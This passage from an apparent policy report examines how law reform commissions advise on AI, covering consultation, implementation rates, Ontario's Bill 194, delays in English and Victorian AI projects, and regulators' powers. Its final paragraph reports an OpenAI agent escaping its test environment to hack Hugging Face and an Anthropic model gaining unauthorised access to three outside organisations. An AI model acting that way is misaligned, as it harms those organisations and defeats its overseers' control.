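Experts can also join a project team. A surveyor worked on the leasehold reforms, and law professors joined the teams on weddings and electronic trade documents. For the self-driving vehicles review, the commission hired an independent economist to write a separate analysis. So a commission can pay for skills it lacks, although the professors were lawyers too. An AI project would benefit from having a machine-learning engineer on the team throughout, because the team has to know what to ask before a panel can help.

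When the other commissioners review a draft, they typically raise 20 or 30 points for discussion, and the review can take a whole day. They usually know less about the subject than the team does, so they are good at noticing unclear explanations and weak legal arguments. They are less likely to catch a technical mistake, because a wrong description of a machine can seem convincing to all five lawyers.

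Open consultation should catch some of these mistakes if the right people reply. When the commission consulted on land registration, nobody who worked mainly in mining answered its questions about mines and minerals. The team noticed this and approached two specialists. That worked because the team knew the mining industry existed and had experts. A team would find it harder to notice that nobody had mentioned a type of AI failure that only a few engineers have seen.

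### How the English commission checked classified evidence

Some facts remain out of reach even when a commission knows whom to ask. The English commission faced this problem in its review of official secrets law. According to the Law Commission, the public consultation ran from February to May 2017. The dispute over classified evidence arose in early 2019, when officials warned against some of the commission's provisional conclusions. To settle it without basing a public report on secret reasons, the commissioners and the government agreed on a procedure:

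1. The government wrote open submissions that contained nothing secret, so that the commission could publish everything in them.
2. Where a point depended on classified evidence, the government described a hypothetical case based on real experience.
3. The criminal law commissioner and the project's senior lawyer inspected the real evidence. They could ask for more detail and question officials.
4. These two people certified to the other commissioners that the hypothetical cases illustrated material risks.
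5. The other commissioners relied only on the public material, and the commission included all the evidence from the open submissions in its 2020 report.

The procedure protected the secrets while letting readers see reasons for the conclusion. Readers still had to trust two people's judgement that the examples were fair, but those people were independent of the government and had seen the originals.

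However, the government supplied its hypothetical cases two years after the commission had received over 1,200 responses in 2017, so those consultees could not have commented on them. In *Law Commission Consultation on Protection of Official Data 2017*, Open Rights Group had already complained that the commission published its consultation paper without the submissions and evidence it had received from government departments. The Bingham Centre, which studies the rule of law, noted that the commission met a wider range of groups after the paper came out, but that industry and charities still had strong reservations.

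### Could the method work for trade secrets?

An AI company could use a similar procedure. It would describe a realistic but fictional failure of its system, and two people from the commission would compare the description with the company's test results and incident reports. The public could debate the example without learning how the system worked. If several companies took part, the commission could combine their evidence so that competitors could not identify any individual company.

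The inspectors would need a mix of skills. A criminal lawyer can judge whether a hypothetical leak resembles a real one, but may not be able to tell whether test results support a company's account of them. One inspector should be an engineer with no stake in the company or its rivals. That person would also need to know which records ought to exist, because a company could hand over only the most flattering ones.

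A larger difficulty is that the procedure suited claims that the government wanted the commission to believe. When officials warned that certain reforms would be dangerous, they had to produce evidence or risk the commission giving the warning little weight. A commission has the same leverage when a company claims that disclosing its training data would ruin it, or that no developer could comply with a proposed rule. It can refuse to rely on the claim until somebody has checked it.

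It has no such leverage over evidence that would hurt the company. If a developer's internal tests show that a product often gives dangerous advice, the developer gains nothing by volunteering them, and the commission may never learn that they exist. Companies do offer evidence when it suits them. The dating app Bumble surveyed its users for the intimate images project and received over 1,000 replies, and the commission quoted the results several times in its report. But Bumble was describing other people's misconduct rather than a fault in its own product.

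A commission could get around part of this problem by asking people who have left the company, customers who have tested the product, or a regulator with the power to demand documents. Like Ontario's commission, it could also recommend a public registry and standard risk assessments, to give later studies better evidence. If a company does agree to an inspection, the commission should carry it out before publishing its consultation paper, so that consultees can challenge the company's examples while the proposals are still open to change.

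## How often governments act on the advice

Ministers and legislators decide what happens to a law reform commission's report, however well the commission consulted. The government first accepts or rejects the recommendations, and often accepts only some. The legislature may then enact all or part of what the government accepted. Finally, ministers usually have to bring the new law into force, and they can delay that indefinitely.

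A government can accept a commission's proposals and later decide not to legislate. In 2013 the English and Scottish commissions proposed new law for Britain's 8,000 or so level crossings, where roads cross railway lines. Ministers accepted the case for legislation in October 2014 but had changed their minds by May 2015, as Teasdale (2021) recounts in *Implementation of Law Reform Proposals in the United Kingdom*. They preferred administrative changes, but a later letter to the Scottish commission did not describe them.

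When a government enacts only some of a commission's proposals, it can leave out the most important ones. The English commission reported in 2016 on customers who lose deposits or gift vouchers when a shop becomes insolvent. According to the UK Government, rules protecting the money in Christmas savings clubs and similar schemes took effect in January 2026, but ministers decided against giving customers higher priority among creditors.

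Even when Parliament enacts a commission's recommendations in full, the law may not change. The Family Law Act 1996 included the recommendations from the Law Commission's 1990 report on the ground for divorce, but no government ever brought that part of the Act into force. The commission still lists the report as "implemented".

### The English record

The Law Commission published 262 law reform reports between 1965 and 31 March 2026, and gives these outcomes:

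| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented, fully or partly | 171 | 65% |
| Accepted, fully or partly, but not yet put into effect | 25 | 10% |
| Accepted, fully or partly, but since abandoned | 6 | 2% |
| No government response yet | 19 | 7% |
| Rejected | 31 | 12% |
| Superseded | 11 | 4% |

The outcomes add up to 263, so the commission has probably counted one report twice, which makes little difference. A larger problem is that the 65% implementation rate includes, according to a footnote, reports that the government has accepted but is still putting into effect. The self-driving vehicles report can therefore count as implemented even though most of the Act based on it is not yet in force.

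The number of reports is also a poor measure of how much the law has changed. The commission published four reports on residential leasehold and commonhold, so one subject counts four times. The short Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 improved the implementation status of two reports, because the commission recommended the reform in 2023 and published the draft bill in a second report a year later.

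Some errors make the record look worse than it is. The commission's advice on smart contracts is still listed as "pending", although it called for no new Act. A 2014 report on regulating health care professionals is listed only as "accepted", although an order based on that work brought two occupations under a new system in 2024. In other cases the two official accounts disagree. The commission lists its 2021 report on when online shoppers come to own their goods as pending, but the UK Government records that the previous government decided not to make the change.

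The total also obscures recent performance because it goes back to 1965. The yearly figures Teasdale collected show that the rate fell from 68% in March 2010 to 64% in March 2021. Over those eleven years the commission published 58 more reports, while the number implemented rose by only 30. In the next five years it published 19, and the number implemented rose by 16. Recent uptake therefore looks considerably better than 65%, although some of the newly implemented reports were old and others were only partly in effect.

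### Why commissions cannot simply be ranked

The Scottish Law Commission seems far more successful than the English one. By the end of 2021, governments had implemented 159 of its 190 reports (84%) in whole or in part, according to Teasdale. He puts the rate in Ireland at around 70%. He also cites the academic Shona Wilson Stark, who thinks a rate of 75% to 85% "seems desirable".

These percentages don't measure quite the same thing, and even the counts for England vary by source. Andrew Burrows, a former commissioner, wrote in 2003 that governments had implemented about half of the commission's 282 reports by the end of 2001. The commission now counts 20 fewer reports over a period 24 years longer, presumably because Burrows included reports that only consolidated or repealed old statutes. The Scottish rate also mostly reflects earlier decades, since that commission added only eight reports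 between 2014 and 2021.

The Scottish Parliament, which handles most Scottish projects, has had a special procedure for law reform bills since 2014. At Westminster, these bills compete for time with the rest of the UK government's programme.

The most serious difficulty with implementation rates is selection bias. Suppose a commission studies ten subjects that ministers already want to reform, and eight of its reports become law. Its implementation rate is 80%. A second commission has the same success with ten such subjects, but also studies ten that no minister wants to reform. If two of those additional reports eventually become law, its rate is 50%, although it has achieved more than the first.

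Differences in how subjects are chosen and reports are handled would distort any ranking that included Australia and New Zealand. In Australia a minister refers every subject, so the government has some interest in every report from the start. New Zealand's commission can choose some of its own subjects, which should lower its rate, but the Cabinet considers every report, which may raise it. Neither country's rate would measure the quality of the advice. In England, the support required under the Protocol filters out projects the government doesn't want before they start, so a rising rate there could reflect greater caution in choosing projects.

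### Devices for raising uptake

Governments and parliaments have tried several ways to stop reports from being forgotten. For example, the Law Commission Act 2009 made the Lord Chancellor's yearly account to Parliament compulsory. Under the agreement that followed in 2010, a minister should send an interim response within six months of a report and a full one within a year, with a timetable for any legislation. If the minister intends to reject the report, the commission may comment before the decision is final.

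Teasdale argues that the yearly report encouraged departments at first but later lost its effect. The Ministry of Justice skipped a year after its January 2017 report, published another in July 2018, and had published none since when he was writing in early 2022. The number of reports awaiting a decision rose from eight in 2013–14 to 24 in 2017–18. The Act contains no penalty for a Lord Chancellor who fails to report.

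He also found some of the explanations very thin. In 1996 the commission made 32 recommendations on who should repair rented property, in a 174-page report. The ministry dismissed them in two sentences, saying the problems did not justify legislation.

The yearly reports have since resumed, so Teasdale's complaint about missing reports is out of date. The Ministry of Justice published one for 2023–24, and the February 2026 report was the tenth. But a yearly duty dating from January 2010 should have produced sixteen by then, so he was right that the duty depends on ministers' willingness to perform it.

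Reporting also seems unlikely to do much for uptake. The Welsh Government has a similar duty and produced all seven of its reports on time between 2016 and 2022, but the last two each recorded no newly implemented proposals and six or seven still waiting. The Scottish Government has no such duty and has resisted calls to report voluntarily, yet Scotland has the highest implementation rate of the three. Wales had few projects, so its figures are weak evidence, but they do show that a government can report on time in years when it implements nothing new.

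The House of Lords procedure has a better record. It moves one of the main debates on a bill from the chamber to a committee room, which saves chamber time, the hardest kind to secure for law reform bills. The Lords have used it for twelve bills since 2009, including those on electronic trade documents and digital assets. A bill must be "uncontroversial", which generally means that all the front benches support it in principle. The procedure is therefore useful for technical corrections to the law, but a bill that imposed new liabilities on AI developers would probably not qualify.

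Sir Grant Hammond, a former president of New Zealand's commission, favoured requiring governments to acknowledge each report in Parliament and announce what they would do about it. Canada's federal minister already has a duty to respond. Such a duty cannot compel a government to agree, but it makes it harder to leave a report unanswered, as governments often do with difficult ones. The English commission still lists as pending its 2007 report on what unmarried couples owe each other when they separate.

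### Uptake on digital subjects

The English commission has done well on digital subjects. In 1989 it recommended new offences for hacking, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act the next year. Its more recent reports have mostly found a use too, according to the Law Commission's list of outcomes at 31 March 2026:

| Report | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive online communications (scoping report) | 2018 | Accepted |
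| Electronic execution of documents | 2019 | Accepted |
| Communications offences | 2021 | Accepted; partly implemented, with more in progress |
| Smart contracts | 2021 | Pending |
| Self-driving vehicles | 2022 | Accepted; implementation in progress |
| Electronic trade documents | 2022 | Implemented |
| Intimate image abuse | 2022 | Accepted; partly implemented |
| Digital assets | 2023 | Accepted in part; partly implemented |
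| Digital assets as personal property | 2024 | Implemented |

The government has rejected none of the nine, compared with 12% of the commission's reports overall. Six of the nine have led to at least one Act.

Selection bias helps to explain this encouraging record. Ministers wanted England to attract business in digital trade, crypto-tokens and self-driving cars. The reports on communications and intimate images mostly proposed punishing individuals whom few politicians would defend. Only the vehicles report deals mainly with AI, and it proposed giving companies a legal route to market in return for taking on duties. The list therefore contains almost no evidence of how a government would treat advice to restrain a profitable use of AI, or to limit the government's own use of it.

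### Intimate images and deepfakes

The intimate images project shows how much the words "partly implemented" can cover. When the commission reported in 2022, English law had several overlapping offences, and a main one required proof that the offender meant to cause distress. The commission recommended a basic offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent, whatever the motive. More serious offences would cover people who acted for sexual gratification or to humiliate the victim. It also recommended criminalising threats to share an image and installing equipment, such as a hidden camera, to take one.

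Parliament dealt with sharing first, in the Online Safety Act 2023, which made it an offence to share an intimate image without consent or to threaten to share one. The offences came into force in January 2024. They cover deepfakes, which are realistic fake images often made with AI from an ordinary photograph, because the image need only appear to show the victim.

The proposals on taking images and installing equipment took longer. The government put them in a Criminal Justice Bill in November 2023, but the bill fell when a general election was called the following year. The next government included similar offences in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. That bill also contains leftover proposals from the commission's 2021 report on communications offences, including one on encouraging serious self-harm.

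Parliament went further on deepfakes than the commission advised. The commission had recommended against making it a crime to create a fake intimate image that nobody shares, partly because the police would struggle to enforce such a law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Ministers brought that offence into force in early 2026.

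The commission's early advice on sharing was sound, because a rule about images that "appear" to show someone applies whatever software made them. Its advice on creation lasted about three years. By then, easy-to-use apps had made the fakes far more common, and many victims objected to the images' existence as well as their circulation. An implementation rate does not show that a legislature accepted a commission's scheme and then overruled the commission on the part that mattered most for AI.

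### Ontario's advice on public sector AI

Ontario is a harder test because its commission chooses its own subjects and the government has no duty to reply. In June 2022 the commission published *Accountable AI*, a study of AI and automated decision-making in welfare benefits, child protection, immigration and other government decisions. The study made 19 recommendations, according to Law Times' *Report includes 19 recommendations to address 'bias' in Ontario government AI systems*. One was to turn into law Ontario's own "Trustworthy AI" policy, which promised "no AI in secret" and a way to challenge decisions.

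Two years later the government introduced Bill 194, the province's first attempt to regulate how public bodies use AI. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission to Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), which drew on *Accountable AI*, made eleven recommendations that June. The commission objected that the AI provisions filled only a page and a half and left most of the important decisions to regulations, which ministers can make without a vote in the legislature.

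On 15 November the Law Commission of Ontario sent a second submission to the legislature's justice committee, this time with the exact wording of its proposed amendments. The bill became law ten days later. Its AI rules are in the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024*, and the preamble is in the longer *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024*.

| Subject | What the commission wanted | What the Act contains |
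|---|---|---|
| Preamble | AI use that respects human rights, procedural fairness and privacy | Privacy only |
| Bodies covered (section 1) | Police, courts and tribunals named in the definition | None of them named; the legislature itself excluded |
| When the duties apply (section 5(1)) | Whenever a public body uses or intends to use AI | Only to bodies and in circumstances that regulations specify |
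| Openness (section 5(2)) | A public registry of AI systems, and notice to people affected, including their right to contest a decision | A duty to inform the public "in accordance with the regulations"; no registry |
| Accountability (section 5(3)) | An impact assessment covering privacy, human rights and procedural fairness | An "accountability framework", with its content left to regulations |
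| Risk (section 5(4)) | Risk categories set by regulation, with independent audits, testing and staff training | Whatever steps regulations require |
| Banned uses (section 5(6)) | Public consultation on what to ban | Power to ban uses by regulation; no duty to consult |
| Oversight | An independent AI Commissioner | No commissioner; regulations may require a person to oversee a system |
| Review | A public review within two years | None |

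The Act covers much the same subjects as the commission did but adopts almost none of what it proposed. A generous scorer could still call *Accountable AI* "implemented in part", since Ontario now has a statute on public sector AI that mentions transparency, accountability and risk. But the government had already promised those things in its own policy, so the commission may have had little influence even on their inclusion.

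Two further sections weaken the Act for anyone harmed by an AI system. Section 12 prevents the Act from creating a duty of care that a person could sue on. Under section 13, a public body's failure to comply does not invalidate its decision. If an agency used a banned system to refuse someone a benefit, that person would need another legal ground to overturn the refusal.

The record of the Standing Committee on Justice Policy (2024), which examined the bill on 21 November, helps to explain the result. Chris Glover, an opposition member, proposed a governance framework with risk assessments, independent compliance reviews and human rights protections. The framework came mainly from the province's privacy commissioner, though another member had cited the law commission's advice on human rights earlier in the meeting. Government members defeated the proposal by six votes to one. The bill's timetable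 also prevented the committee from writing new amendments that day.

Brian Riddell, for the government, argued that the framework would duplicate existing rules and reduce "the flexibility needed to adapt to rapidly evolving technologies". The point about flexibility is fair, and the English commission relied on the same reasoning when it left much of the self-driving vehicles scheme to regulators. But Ontario's commission had also proposed leaving the risk categories to regulations. The measures it wanted in the Act itself, such as coverage of the police, a public registry, impact assessments and an independent commissioner, would not need rewriting for each new AI model.

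Patricia Kosseim, the privacy commissioner, had no more success than the law commission. After the bill passed, she criticised it for lacking transparency and explicit independent oversight (Singh 2024, *Privacy Commissioner*).

The government can still adopt much of the advice without another Act. Section 7 lets the provincial cabinet prescribe what an accountability framework must contain, what the public must be told and which uses to ban. The OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, reports that the Act came into force in January 2025 and describes the AI provisions as powers to set requirements. The duties in section 5 do not apply to anyone until regulations name the bodies and circumstances covered.

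### Influence without legislation

Some advice takes effect without a minister's help. In *Kleinwort Benson v Lincoln City Council*, English judges changed the law on payments made under a mistake of law, and the Law Commission counts the decision as partly implementing a 1994 report. The Commission's 2011 recommendations on expert evidence in criminal trials took effect through court rules. Court rules could also suit AI evidence, because rule-makers can usually change them faster than Parliament can change a statute.

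The English commission also counts how often politicians mention it, and recorded 195 mentions in Hansard in 2025–26. Mentions are a weak measure of influence. Ontario's commission, for example, was mentioned in the debate on Bill 194, but its side lost the vote.

Ontario's commission has a more practical way around an unresponsive government. In November 2024, the month Bill 194 became law, the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission released a human rights impact assessment for AI, which the Law Commission describes as the first based on Canadian human rights law. Public bodies and private companies can use this step-by-step guide to look for discrimination in an AI system and reduce it. The Law Commission published a background paper on the benefits and limits of such assessments in March 2025, and the two commissions are now revising the tool after consultations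 and changes in the law.

A guide like this can reach private companies, which the new Act does not cover, and can be updated without waiting for a bill. It may help a careful organisation find problems before it buys or launches a system, but it is voluntary, so careless organisations, whose systems probably need the assessment most, can ignore it. The cabinet could make the assessment compulsory for public bodies by regulation under section 7, which would give the commission one of the things the legislature left out of the Act.

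## How long the advice takes

A government can accept good advice and still get it too late. Green's estimate of five or six years runs from the start of a project to legislation, so it omits the wait before the project starts and the wait after the Act passes. The full path has five intervals:

1. Adoption: someone suggests a subject, and the commission takes it on through a programme or a reference.
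2. Study: the commission researches, consults and reports.
3. Reply: the government decides what to do about the report.
4. Legislation: the legislature passes an Act.
5. Commencement: ministers bring the Act into force.

The table gives each interval in months where the dates are known. When the government's reply has no separate date, the months to legislation are counted from the date of the report.

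| Project | Adoption | Study | Reply | Legislation | Commencement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh coal tips | Request in October 2020 | 17 (to March 2022) | No separate date | 42 (to September 2025) | 19 (to April 2027, expected) |
| Self-driving vehicles | Programme agreed in November 2017 | 50 (to January 2022) | No separate date | 28 (to May 2024) | 38 to 43 (to late 2027, planned) |
| Aviation autonomy | Request; work began in September 2022 | 44 (to May 2026) | Full reply due by May 2027 | Not reached | Not reached |
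| Product liability | 53 (March 2021 to September 2025) | About 26 (to late 2027, expected) | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Public-sector ADM | 53 (March 2021 to September 2025) | No publication planned before April 2027 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI in Victoria's courts | Request in May 2024 | 21 (to February 2026) | No deadline | Guidelines need no Act | Not applicable |

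This report counts the wait for self-driving vehicles from the day the commissioners agreed the Law Commission's *13th Programme of Law Reform* (2017), so the true wait was longer. Even by this count, the whole scheme will take about ten years to come into operation, if the government keeps to its plan.

The government can reply quickly when ministers already want to act. In July 2025 the Law Commission reported on evidence in sexual offence trials, and about five months later the government announced reforms that drew on the report. But a quick reply may commit the government to little. Ministers welcomed the commission's report on wills the day it appeared in May 2025 and promised further announcements, but the commission still listed it as pending in March 2026.

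A slow government reply can also delay the next project. The commission wanted to continue its work on how divorcing couples divide their money. It could not add the subject to its new programme, the Law Gazette reports, because the government had not yet answered an earlier paper on it.

### Coal tips: a fast report and a slower law

The Welsh Government asked for advice on disused coal tips in October 2020, and the commission reported in March 2022. That is fast for a project with a full public consultation. The subject was a single physical hazard, and the government badly wanted an answer.

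The next stage took more than twice as long. The Welsh parliament, the Senedd, passed a bill in July 2025, which became law on 11 September. The Act creates a public authority to supervise the tips and is meant to prevent landslides rather than respond to them. The Welsh Government expects the Act to be fully in force on 1 April 2027 and has set up a team to make sure the authority can operate from its first day. It says its policy "evolved" after the commission reported, which explains some of the delay.

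The period from the request to that date is 78 months, and the commission's study took 17 of them. If the commission had finished in half the time, people living below the tips would have benefited less than nine months sooner. An urgent AI project could face similar delays, especially if the commission recommended a new regulator. The report might be ready in a year and a half, but the government would still have to write a bill, get it passed, hire staff and find them an office.

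### Public-sector ADM: four years to get started

On 24 March 2021, some twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the English commission opened the consultation on its fourteenth programme and listed automated decision-making among nineteen possible subjects. The law firm Burges Salmon warned in a note for clients, *Automated decision-making by public bodies*, that a report "may take many years". The charity Public Law Project was keen for work to begin, and in August 2021 its research fellow Tatiana Kazim argued in *Governing the automation of public decision-making* that a new legal framework could play a fundamental role in keeping such decisions fair and lawful.

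The consultation closed in July 2021. According to the Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025), the commission stopped developing the programme in February 2023 because the government was focused on its priorities for the rest of the parliamentary term and the commission's staff were fully occupied. The commission resumed work after the July 2024 general election. The commissioners agreed the final list in April 2025, and the programme went before Parliament that September. By then the commission was calling a coherent framework for automated decision-making "the most significant current challenge in public law".

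Six of the other eighteen subjects moved much faster because ministers referred them to the commission without waiting for the programme. One was the law of arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute choose a private judge. The commission reported on it in 2023, and the Arbitration Act 2025 became law in February 2025. Arbitration had gone from a suggestion to a statute before the ADM project had approval. The arbitration project served a valuable London industry, while the ADM project would examine how government departments behave, and this difference very likely influenced ministers.

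The ADM project has moved slowly since its adoption too. The Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists it among 20 projects under way in April 2026. But the commission left it out of the table of public law projects in its latest annual report, and set no target for publishing anything on it before April 2027. Staff have discussed the subject with officials, judges and academics. The project is due to begin with a scoping phase to identify the main ADM systems across government and the legal barriers they face. The commission may then recommend a general legal framework, separate reforms for particular departments, or only a guide to good practice.

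If the study takes as long as the one on self-driving vehicles, the commission will report in late 2029. If Parliament then takes as long as it did with vehicles, an Act will follow in early 2032, eleven years after the commission first raised the subject.

New Zealand may well finish first. Its justice minister asked for a similar review in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). The New Zealand commission plans to consult in 2027 and report by mid-2028. The review's terms of reference cover systems that only advise a human official, systems that decide alone, and agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision.

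Parliament has meanwhile changed part of the law that the English commission is supposed to study. Since 5 February 2026, people have had new safeguards when a significant decision about them uses personal data and is fully automated. They can receive information about the decision, respond to it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. But *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. The commission still has much to do on such decisions, and it must now fit its advice around a recent statute and the systems that departments have bought and built since 2021.

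### Victoria's inquiry into AI in courts

The Victorian Law Reform Commission spent 21 months on its inquiry into AI in the state's courts and tribunals, while the technology and its use kept changing. The inquiry began on 8 May 2024, after ministers asked the commission to recommend legislative reforms and principles for using AI safely. The project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals*, shows that the consultation paper followed in October and that responses were due by 12 December.

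The report reached Parliament on 3 February 2026. It was the first by an Australian law reform body on AI in courts, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Victorian Law Reform Commission releases Australia's first inquiry into AI use* (2026). The centre, which studies automated decisions, has some stake in the project because several of its researchers sat on the inquiry's expert group. The commission received 29 written submissions and held 49 consultations with 52 people and organisations, including courts, lawyers, human rights bodies and technology groups.

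The commission found that more than a third of Victorian lawyers were using AI, as were some expert witnesses and people representing themselves. Courts had begun a few pilots. The commission thought AI could make courts more efficient and easier to use, but worried about confidential information, bias and mistakes. A growing number of court documents contained material that AI had made up.

Its 30 recommendations are based on eight principles for using AI safely and keeping public trust in the courts. The commission recommended guidelines on how judges, court staff and court users should apply the principles, along with training and governance arrangements for AI. It chose principles over detailed rules because AI was changing quickly. It explained that most of its projects deal with existing legal problems, whereas this one "required us to anticipate how AI will be used".

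That reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose a court required lawyers to check that every case an AI system cites exists. The rule would catch invented cases, a common fault in 2024, but not real cases that the system misdescribed. A principle that lawyers are responsible for everything they file would cover both faults and any that appear later.

Principles are less helpful to someone who has no lawyer and wants to know whether to tell the judge that a chatbot drafted their statement. Two judges could apply the same principle and give different answers. The guidelines therefore have to supply the detail, and someone has to keep them up to date. Detailed rules are still needed, but the commission has moved them into documents that are easier to change.

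This also means the advice can take effect sooner. Victoria's government has no duty to reply to the report and could leave it unanswered for years, but the courts can adopt principles and issue guidelines for their own users without waiting for an Act. For such recommendations, the last two intervals almost disappear.

### Which advice would have gone stale

AI improved a great deal in the time these projects took. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

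That is a sixteenfold rise in about thirteen months. The English product liability project started a month before the first score and opened its consultation a month before the second. Anthropic's table also lists about 21% for two earlier models, so the best score roughly doubled while the consultation was open. Over the same thirteen months, the ADM project went from adoption to somewhere in its scoping phase.

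Freelance work is only one measure of ability, and whether a better score makes a recommended rule wrong depends on the facts behind the recommendation. A rule that a producer must pay for injuries caused by its software works the same way whether the software succeeds at 2% of its tasks or 40%. The same is true of a duty to tell a regulator about a known danger, or a right to be told why a public body refused a benefit. If anything, such rules become more useful as people rely on AI for more of their work.

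Advice based on what AI cannot do dates much faster. In July 2025 the Law Commission thought it unclear whether any existing system was advanced enough to justify legal personality. Someone would need to review that assessment, but the main objection to legal personality, that developers could use the system as a shield against claims, has not weakened. The commission's expectation that no aircraft using advanced AI will be certified for at least a decade may also need an early review.

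Rules that rely on human supervision can lose their value more gradually. An official who checks an AI system's work expects mistakes when the system often fails, but may stop looking carefully as it improves. The commissions found the same problem of passivity in drivers. The new British safeguards depend on whether human involvement is "meaningful", and the same official could pass that test one year and fail it the next even if the law's wording stayed the same.

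Some rules in an Act can last longer than others. The Law Commission first reported on defective products in 1977, and Parliament passed the Consumer Protection Act ten years later. The Act's main principle, that a producer must pay even if it took every care, has lasted almost forty years, and the commission does not propose to abandon it. But the Act defines a product as goods or electricity, which became a poor fit once people began to download software. The wording of that definition mattered more than the ten-year wait for legislation.

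Advice can also go out of date when other lawmakers act first. CMS's *Product Liability reform* notes that Northern Ireland is to adopt the European Union's new product liability rules by 9 December 2026. The commission's final report for England and Wales is due about a year later. By then, companies that sell throughout the United Kingdom will have begun to adapt to the European rules, and they may resist a second set that differs only slightly.

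### Ways to speed up or update advice

A commission can publish a discussion paper before it is ready to recommend anything. The Law Commission says that its discussion and scoping papers, such as *AI and the Law*, are often shorter and quicker to produce than full reports. *AI and the Law* (Law Commission, 2025) warns that legal uncertainty can make insurance hard to obtain, which may stop a project from starting or leave injured people without compensation. That early warning is useful to ministers, although it does not tell them what to enact.

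The paper may already have had some effect. The Law Commission says in its business plan that it has accepted references on topics such as "Civil Liability and AI", though its list of current work includes no project of that name.

A discussion paper can also go years without follow-up. In July 2013 the Law Commission published one on the defence of insanity, with provisional proposals for reforming rules that date from 1843. It then gave priority to a related project on defendants who are unfit to stand trial, and added insanity back to its programme in September 2025, twelve years after the paper. A discussion paper on AI would need to be almost entirely rewritten after that long.

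When part of a subject is urgent, a commission can publish an interim report on that part first. The English commission was already consulting on contempt of court, the law against interfering with court cases, when a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024. Riots followed, and people argued about what the police and the press could lawfully say about a suspect. Ministers asked the commission to speed up its work on that question. It held a short extra consultation in March 2025 and published the first part of its report in November, 16 months after the original consultation paper.

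Publishing the urgent recommendations first delayed the rest of the project. The Law Commission had planned to publish the second part in 2026 but now expects to publish it in early 2027. The draft bill will come with the second part, so drafters have not yet tested the urgent recommendations as thoroughly as they normally would.

A commission can take the smaller step of issuing an interim statement. In June 2025, seven months after its first consultation paper on business tenancies, the commission announced its provisional view that landlords and tenants should remain free to agree that a tenant will have no right to renew. Businesses could then plan on that basis while the commission worked on the technical details. It could do the same for product liability by announcing early next year whether it still thinks software should count as a product. But a commission may become reluctant to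 change its mind once people rely on its provisional view.

The coal tips and arbitration projects show how much time a direct request from ministers can save. A request on AI could avoid most of the 53 months that the product liability and automated decision-making projects spent waiting for the programme. But the commission would have no extra lawyers, so other projects would have to wait.

The commission paused its administrative review project for the coal tips work, and still listed it as paused in its 2026 annual report. The project bears directly on AI because one of its aims is to prepare for the growing use of automation in public decisions. Expedited references also favour subjects that ministers find urgent, which so far have not included their own departments' use of AI.

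When people mainly need to know what the law already is, a body other than a law reform commission may be able to tell them sooner. CMS's *How should the law respond when AI causes harm?* (2026) reported on 5 February that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce had opened a consultation on its draft statement about AI harms. The final statement was out by 21 July. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), it concludes that English law can largely deal with such harms without a special liability regime for AI.

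The taskforce went from consultation to publication in less than six months, far faster than any law reform project in the table. It could work that quickly because it was explaining the law, not designing a replacement. Its statement does not bind judges and cannot fix a statute that leaves out downloaded software. It can also become outdated. The draft defined AI partly by how opaque its reasoning is, so the definition may need revising if engineers learn to explain what their models are doing.

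**Standing references.** All these methods produce a document that starts to go out of date the day it appears. Under a standing reference, a minister would ask the commission to keep one subject under review and update its advice at fixed intervals, perhaps every year. The commission would keep a small team on AI, so it would not have to find new lawyers and teach them the technology for each project.

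The English commission has no standing reference of this kind for AI. The nearest precedent is its work on digital assets, in which each stage built on the one before and Parliament was able to pass a short Act while the commission continued with harder questions. But each stage was a separate project with its own approval, and the commission had no general duty to correct its earlier advice.

Yearly updates would need few staff. The commission has the equivalent of about 55 full-time lawyers and research assistants, so a team of two would be less than 4% of the total. But the same engineers, charities and companies would have to answer consultation questions every year, and many would stop replying. Ministers might also use the next update as an excuse to put off a decision on the last one. To limit both problems, the commission could publish a full review every three years and a short yearly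 note listing only the recommendations it no longer supports.

A standing reference would also need steady support from a sponsoring department, and present arrangements are poorly designed for that. Under the Protocol, departments support a proposed project with an expected end, and they usually fund one project at a time. The Law Commission plans to review the Protocol and its funding with the Ministry of Justice during 2026–27. That review could settle whether a department may commit once to a continuing subject or must agree again before every update.

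## Regulators as advisers

A regulator already has much of what a standing reference on AI would give a law reform commission. Its staff follow one field year after year and can revise their guidance without asking a minister to approve a new project. They also learn from work that a law reform commission never does, such as handling complaints, inspecting companies and imposing fines.

### Compulsory evidence

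Unlike a law reform commission, a regulator can often force a company to answer its questions. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

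Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models.

That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

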